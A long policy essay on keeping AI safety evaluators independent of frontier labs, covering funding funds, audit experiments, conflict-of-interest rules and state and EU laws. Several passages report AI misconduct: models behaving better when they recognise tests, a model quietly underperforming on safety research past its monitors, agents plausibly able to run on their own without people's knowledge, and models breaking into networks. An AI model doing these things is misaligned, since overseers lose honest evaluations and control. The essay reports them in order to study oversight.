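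Small differences between the models don't mean much, because the test uses only 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. If each scenario had just one variant, 0.8% would be a single run out of 125. Gray Swan also has a tie to OpenAI, the lab at the top of its table. Zico Kolter, a Gray Swan co-founder, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety committee. There is no sign that this affected the results, but outsiders can't easily check because the test questions are private.

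Other evaluators have also compared labs. AISI applied one definition of cheating to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using an automated monitor that read the models' reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI probably couldn't run such a monitor on Claude, because Anthropic would be reluctant to give a competitor Claude's full reasoning. METR's spring assessment covered the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and none of those labs could have examined the other three in this way. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without people's knowledge.

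### Regulators who depend on the company's data

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American laboratory tests because their software recognized the tests and reduced emissions during them. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported that one of the cars emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on ordinary roads. An AI model that can recognize a safety test could similarly behave better during the test than in ordinary use, even if nobody at the lab intended it to.

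Outside evaluators with access to company data still depend on the company if it selects the data. METR (2026) based its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, though it also ran a few tests of its own. METR had far more evidence than the public, but it wouldn't necessarily have known if Anthropic had left out a benchmark with a worrying score.

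Governments that can run their own tests are in a better position. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI built a simulated company network without deliberately planting a way in. Both models broke into it with their cyber safeguards off. This supported the "Critical" risk rating that OpenAI had given them, and the British government didn't have to take OpenAI's word for it. But AISI couldn't have run the same test without OpenAI's cooperation, so its independence is limited.

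### Fewer experts outside the labs

In 2025, Tomek Korbak of AISI and Mikita Balesni of Apollo were lead authors on a paper about monitoring models' chains of thought. Both later joined OpenAI, so outside evaluators could no longer employ them, and OpenAI dismissed them in 2026. The dismissed staff said they feared the episode had discouraged people at the company from speaking openly about safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

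People also move from labs to evaluators. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once worked at OpenAI, and METR hired an economist who had been a data scientist there. Knowing how a lab operates makes them more useful to an evaluator, though some critics consider them too close to the industry. A count of moves in both directions would be better evidence than a few well-known names.

The loss could still be serious because the field is small and governments depend on it. METR works with AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office. If a lab hired most of METR's staff, as Anthropic did with Humanloop, both bodies would lose advice as well as test results.

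### Why the labs might do it better

The labs have unreleased models, complete training records and many staff who use the models every day. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unexpected failures in a model trained to work on long tasks. Staff found the failures during limited internal use, after the company's existing tests had missed them. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions, and gave users more control before restoring limited access. An outside evaluator visiting for six weeks could easily have missed these failures and wouldn't have had the authority to pause access.

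Labs also sometimes publish findings that make them look bad. OpenAI revealed, apparently without being forced to, that its flagship model was quietly doing worse work on safety research and that its monitors had mostly missed it. The problem appeared in researchers' daily work, so outsiders would have struggled to discover it.

OpenAI's account is weaker evidence that we can rely on labs to publish bad news. A lab that finds ten serious problems will look candid if it reports eight, but it might also look candid if it reports two, because outsiders can't count the rest. Labs may also be more open when they expect someone else to find the problem. OpenAI published its account 12 days before announcing that METR and three other groups would examine its systems. The timing could be a coincidence, but we don't know how candid labs would be if nobody outside could check.

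Built-in tools also have the big advantage of reaching customers who would never buy a safety tool. Suppose 1,000 small retailers each face one attack. An independent guardrail stops 95% of attacks, but only 100 retailers buy it, so it stops 95 attacks. The lab's guardrail stops only 70%, but every retailer gets it, so it stops 700. Even if the lab's entry drove the better product off the market, the retailers as a group would be much safer. They would be safer still if the 100 that bought the independent guardrail could keep using it alongside the lab's.

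This gives most customers a good reason to welcome the labs' tools. It matters less for tests done on the public's behalf, because the public can't act on results it never hears about.

### How long do in-house checks last?

A lab that builds a good safety team can also reorganize it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July (repeated in Dent 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). The team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to prevent them. OpenAI denied the report, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team".

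The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle areas such as biological and cyber risk, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI preparedness team*. OpenAI says the people responsible for cyber risk, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The dispute is partly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, while the Financial Times hadn't withdrawn its report.

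The new arrangement could work well, because a biologist who sits with the people training a model may notice problems sooner than one in a separate department. But Constantin worried that no single team now had the whole picture, and the change came only weeks after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. It also followed the departure of Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). An outsider can't judge from an organization chart whether the checks have become weaker, because it doesn't show who can delay a release or whether they have enough staff.

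An earlier case is less disputed. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later, after both of its leaders left.

A lab can end an in-house check without persuading anyone else, much as Facebook closed CrowdTangle. It may have the strongest reason to do so when the check is causing delays. Outside evaluators close too, but usually because they run out of money.

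### Labs that test each other

A rival lab has the skills and computing power that most nonprofits lack, and little reason to protect the company it is testing. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on some of the other's released models and published the results. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some of its tests for made-up answers. The two companies have also come close to a deal to stress-test each other's AI, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*.

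Cross-testing between labs should reduce blind spots, because they have different tests and different ideas about what to look for. It also lets two companies compare models on a common scale, at least for the tests they share. But the labs train similar kinds of models on much of the same public text, so some blind spots would remain.

A bigger problem is that each lab can retaliate against the other. If OpenAI published a damaging report about Claude, Anthropic could respond with one about GPT. Both might prefer to exchange their worst findings privately. This would still help them fix the flaws, but the public would learn less than it would from an evaluator with no model of its own. The two labs might also tacitly agree to avoid findings that would lead governments to restrict them both.

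Competition could also end cross-testing between labs at any time. In August 2025, the month OpenAI and Anthropic published their results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though it said it would still allow safety testing. A lab would be even more careful about giving a rival access to an unreleased model, since the rival could learn what it was about to launch. Cross-testing is worth doing, but it seems better for finding flaws than for holding the labs to account.

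### Which jobs can a lab-owned tool do?

Whether ownership matters depends on what the tool is for.

| Job | Can a lab-owned tool do it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop attacks on a customer's application | Yes | The customer can see the losses and switch tools |
| Find and fix flaws before release | Yes, often better than an outsider's | The lab has more access and can change the model |
| Monitor training and internal use | Yes | The lab is always there, though others can't tell how well it works |
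| Give a second opinion | Partly | Separate teams help, but they may share data and assumptions |
| Compare several labs | Partly | It can test rivals' released models, but rarely their internal ones |
| Supply data to a regulator | Partly | It can supply records but can't prove that they are complete |
| Show the public that a lab kept its promises | No | The lab would be judging itself |
| Publish a finding the lab wants to hide | No | The lab decides what to publish |
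| Keep working after the lab loses interest | No, unless outsiders can run it themselves | The lab can close the tool or reassign its staff |

A tool that a lab wrote can still do some of the jobs in the lower rows if someone else runs it. AISI simulated its attacks with Petri, an open-source testing tool that Anthropic first released in 2025. AISI still chose the scenarios, tested a competitor's model and published the results. It could do the same with Claude, as long as Anthropic gave it access to the model.

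## Which laws and funding arrangements could keep evaluators independent?

The four parts of an evaluator's independence (ownership, payment, access and publication) need different remedies. The best evidence is about payment and comes from factory pollution in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to commission an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's water and air, and reports to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board. The board could decertify a dishonest auditor, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants chose and paid their own auditors, and a plant could buy a report for as little as $200, less than it cost to take the measurements.

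Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and put a random half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough for a proper audit. Other plants paid 24,000 rupees on average.
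- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't chosen them.

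The plants also cut their pollution by 28% on average, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the board's penalties, so accurate audits changed behavior where the board was likely to act on them. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was just over.

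Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. The bonus probably helped, because the pollution that auditors reported rose sharply when it began. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have done much without the re-checks, since an auditor could simply have kept the extra money. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits.

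Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015, and software now picks the auditors. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the board still hadn't introduced the on-site re-checks. The version Gujarat adopted is weaker than the one in the experiment, so it may not work as well. Two other states studied the reform but made no changes.

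### From factories to AI labs

Re-checking an AI evaluation would mean giving a second evaluator the same model, records and question, then comparing the two reports. Labs would have to keep old versions of their models for this. Differences between the reports would be harder to interpret than differences between two sulfur dioxide measurements, because careful evaluators can disagree about whether a model is deceptive.

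The gains would probably be smaller than in Gujarat, where some auditors apparently weren't taking measurements at all. Nobody has accused METR or Transluce of anything like that. Changing who pays also wouldn't solve the problem of access, because a lab can withhold its logs more easily than a factory can hide its chimney.

### A common fund for evaluations

Kalkar and colleagues want to separate payment from evaluation in a similar way. A law would make AI companies pay into a common fund, with higher fees for more complex assessments. An administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them, and neither the companies nor the evaluators would help govern the fund.

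Qualified evaluators would bid for each assessment with a plan stating the question, the methods and the access they needed. A committee would reject weak plans before comparing prices. The company could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't propose a replacement. Evaluators would be paid for completing agreed stages of work, whatever they found. The administrator would also keep a reserve for repeating assessments and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto that work.

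Under this arrangement, Anthropic would pay the money it plans to give Accenture into the fund instead. Accenture could bid for the work, but its other business with Anthropic would count against its bid. Anthropic couldn't reward a lenient report by renewing the contract.

Such a fund has only partial precedents. American public companies must pay fees to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors, but each company still pays its own auditor. Drug companies' fees help pay for the government's reviews of new drugs, but the regulator negotiates the program's terms with the industry every five years. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired the auditor directly.

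Labs could fund evaluators through a trust without waiting for a law. Meta put $130 million in an irrevocable trust to cover six years of its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta can't take the money back, but the board depends on Meta for more when the money runs out. If several labs paid into one trust, no single lab could close it by refusing to renew its funding.

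The main objection to having a committee choose evaluators is capture, because a lab that can't choose its own evaluator has a reason to influence the people who do. Kalkar and colleagues would give committee members fixed terms and make them disclose conflicts of interest. A lottery among qualified bidders would leave labs even less to lobby for, although it might not pick the evaluator best suited to the job.

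### What the law changed after Enron

Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for other work than for auditing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 therefore bans firms that audit public companies from also selling them certain services, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial software. A committee of independent directors must hire the auditor, and the partner in charge must change every five years. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, wanted companies to change audit firms periodically too, but Congress didn't require it.

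There isn't much evidence that the bans themselves improved audits. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) used fees from before the Act to compare companies that had to correct their accounts with companies that didn't. It found no significant link between corrections and fees for two services that the Act banned, software design and internal auditing. Companies that bought more tax advice from their auditor had fewer corrections, perhaps because knowing a client well sometimes makes an auditor better.

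The evidence for inspections is stronger. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't because foreign governments kept its inspectors out. The auditors subject to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. This fits with the importance of re-checks in Gujarat.

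Inspections work only if the firm being inspected doesn't know in advance what the inspectors will look at. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from its regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board was about to inspect, and improved the paperwork for some of them. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 for this and other misconduct. An AI evaluator that knew which of its reports a second evaluator would repeat could improve the paperwork for those reports in the same way.

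A ban would still be useful for the clearest conflicts of interest in AI. US rules already stop an auditor from running a joint business with a company it audits, though it can buy the company's products like any other customer. Under a similar rule, Accenture could keep using Claude Code but would have to give up either its joint business group with Anthropic or the evaluation contract. Kalkar and colleagues would also stop evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. Goodfire then couldn't evaluate OpenAI while it was also paid to help fix OpenAI's training problems. Under such rules, labs would get less practical help from the people who know their weaknesses best.

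### Could merger control stop a lab from buying an evaluator?

Competition authorities can block a purchase, but they may not hear about a small one. In the United States, companies generally have to report a deal only if it is worth more than about $130 million, though the authorities can investigate smaller ones. PitchBook valued Promptfoo at $119 million, which is below that threshold, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it paid for the company.

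European merger thresholds depend mostly on revenue, and start-ups often have little. But some national authorities can call in smaller deals and refer them to the European Commission, as Italy did in 2024 when the chipmaker Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli start-up. That year, Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, counted as a merger. Both deals went through, but they show that authorities can sometimes review small purchases and even team hires like Anthropic's from Humanloop.

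The legal test is a bigger obstacle, because authorities ask whether a deal would substantially reduce competition, not whether the public would lose an outside check on a lab. Promptfoo's customers could still choose NVIDIA's garak or one of several commercial tools, so authorities reviewing OpenAI's purchase would probably have approved it. However, an authority could reasonably treat neutrality as part of a testing tool's quality, and make the buyer promise to keep supporting rivals' models and to keep customers' results away from its own engineers.

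An authority would have a stronger case if a lab tried to buy one of the few organizations able to assess frontier labs. But a lab is more likely to hire the staff of a nonprofit such as METR or Transluce than to buy the organization. A simpler safeguard is to bar any company from auditing its owner, as Illinois does.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. The auditor's pay can't depend on the result, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. Anthropic owns a stake in Goodfire, so it couldn't hire Goodfire as its auditor, but OpenAI could.

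The Act's definitions don't include "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would count as one. A developer can also keep the same auditor indefinitely, and no state agency has to approve its choice.

The audit covers compliance with the Act, which mainly requires each developer to write a plan for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. If the plan promises only a weak test of a model's hacking ability, a developer that runs the weak test has followed the plan. Brundage and colleagues worry that AI auditing could become a checkbox exercise, which seems more likely when developers write the commitments they are audited against. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, which leaves some room for judgment.

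Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, including the unredacted versions of documents the developer publishes. But the developer can require them to work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. These limits are partly a sensible response to the risk of leaks. Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site work can be safer than sending secrets elsewhere, even though visitors may come across other sensitive information. They suggest vetting evaluators and limiting what they take away. A ban on notes is more worrying, because an auditor without notes would struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputed. Kalkar and colleagues would let a neutral arbitrator settle disputes about access, but the Act's audit rules don't provide for one.

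The developer has 30 days to publish the auditor's report. It can remove trade secrets and security details, though it has to explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The state is also entitled only to a redacted copy, so it may not be able to check whether the developer removed too much.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Even for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum first penalty would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue. In Gujarat, the plants that cut their pollution were the ones that risked losing their electricity.

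### Other laws and bills

| Law | Is outside evaluation compulsory? | Who picks the evaluator? | Who sees the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | The state and the public, after redactions |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The company, if it wants an evaluation | Nobody is guaranteed a result |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No | The state approves up to five organizations | The company, which may use it in court |
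| EU AI Act | No, but the European Commission can run its own | The Commission, for its own evaluations | The Commission |
| EU code of practice | Yes for companies that sign, with exceptions | The developer | The Commission, and sometimes the public in summary |

California has started with the evaluators rather than the labs. The governor signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Under the law, a state agency will decide which organizations qualify as independent verifiers. Evaluation remains voluntary, says the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. The companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. CalMatters reports that the agency can investigate auditors, remove them from the register and refer them to the state's attorney general.

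The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature because there were no agreed standards for judging an AI auditor's work, according to Citizen Portal. The criticism is fair, since an official register could make a poor auditor look respectable. Still, California will be able to punish dishonest auditors, and its approach would work better combined with that of Illinois, which has made audits compulsory without saying who will check the auditors.

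Connecticut's voluntary pilot lets a company whose AI system passes use the result to support its defense in a civil case. This could attract companies that would otherwise avoid evaluation, but it also makes a lenient verifier more valuable to them.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, but lets them do the work themselves. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice agree to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Meta refused to sign. The EU's strongest power is that the Commission can demand access to a model, appoint its own experts to evaluate it, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. No American state has given itself this power. The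 Digital Services Act similarly takes some decisions about researchers' access away from the platforms.

The FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months and have the Commerce Department license the verifiers. A discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, proposed a similar scheme but would have overridden some state laws. By early December there was also a draft SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None of these is law, and the texts keep changing.

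Licensing alone wouldn't make the verifiers independent, because a lab choosing among five licensed verifiers could still pick the most lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks did this with government-designated credit rating agencies, taking their business elsewhere if one refused to give a top rating. In any federal law, it would therefore matter a great deal who assigns the verifier and whether the government gets the full report directly from the verifier or an edited copy from the lab.

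### Public evaluators

A government institute doesn't need a lab's money. Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a task force that started with £100 million of public funding in 2023, and it has no product to sell to the labs. It can also work with classified information about weapons, which few nonprofits can do.

Its access still depends on the labs' agreement, but a law could require them to grant it. Charnock and colleagues point out that on-site inspection is already common in banking, nuclear power and meat production. Meat inspectors, for example, don't need a slaughterhouse's invitation to return.

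Public evaluators face political pressure. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same day, it announced a partnership with Anthropic to use AI in public services. A government that wants a lab's help or investment may be reluctant to embarrass it, and can cite national security to keep an awkward finding secret. Public salaries also make it hard for these evaluators to compete with labs for staff.

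Private evaluators and public institutes have different weaknesses, so each could check the other. For example, a public institute could repeat a random sample of private evaluators' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The institute would have to be separate from the agency that licenses evaluators, or it might hesitate to expose one the agency had approved.

### Tools that anyone can copy

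An open-source license protects a tool against a bad owner without a regulator's help. In 2023 the software company HashiCorp restricted the license of Terraform, a popular tool for managing cloud servers. Within weeks, several companies whose products relied on Terraform had started a fork from the last open version. They pledged to pay for full-time developers, and the fork, OpenTofu, now belongs to the Linux Foundation.

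A fork of Promptfoo would also need someone to pay its developers. Security companies that use the tool would have a reason to pay them. So would a common fund like the one Kalkar and colleagues propose, which would spend part of its money on testing methods that every evaluator can use. The possibility of a fork may also discourage OpenAI from making Promptfoo worse, because OpenAI would gain little if the users left.

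It may be better still if no lab owns the tool in the first place. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, an open-source program that any lab or evaluator can use to run evaluations. But neither a fork nor a public tool gives evaluators access to unreleased models.

### Too few evaluators

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while OpenAI's program has four outside assessors, and strict conflict rules would exclude some of them from some labs. A lottery among three or four candidates would still stop a lab from choosing its own evaluator, but repeating it every year would waste a lot of effort, because a new evaluator needs time to learn how a lab works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated clients. A fixed term of, say, three years would give an evaluator that time, and if the lab couldn't shorten or extend the term, the evaluator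 would have less reason to please it.

Regulation can also drive small firms out. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* that more than 600 small firms stopped auditing American public companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The firms that left tended to be worse than those that stayed, and their former clients seem to have got better audits afterwards. AI has far fewer evaluators to lose, though, and a licensing requirement could exclude a small team with a rare skill in testing models because it is bad at applying for a license.

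Kalkar and colleagues would require less paperwork from small evaluators, license them for particular kinds of work, and let them join a larger organization that takes responsibility for the whole assessment. Their fund would also make grants to newcomers. Who pays for the licensing system matters too. California's agency expected an earlier version of its auditor register to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 100 auditors split that cost equally, each would owe $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which Accenture could easily afford but a three-person nonprofit probably couldn't.
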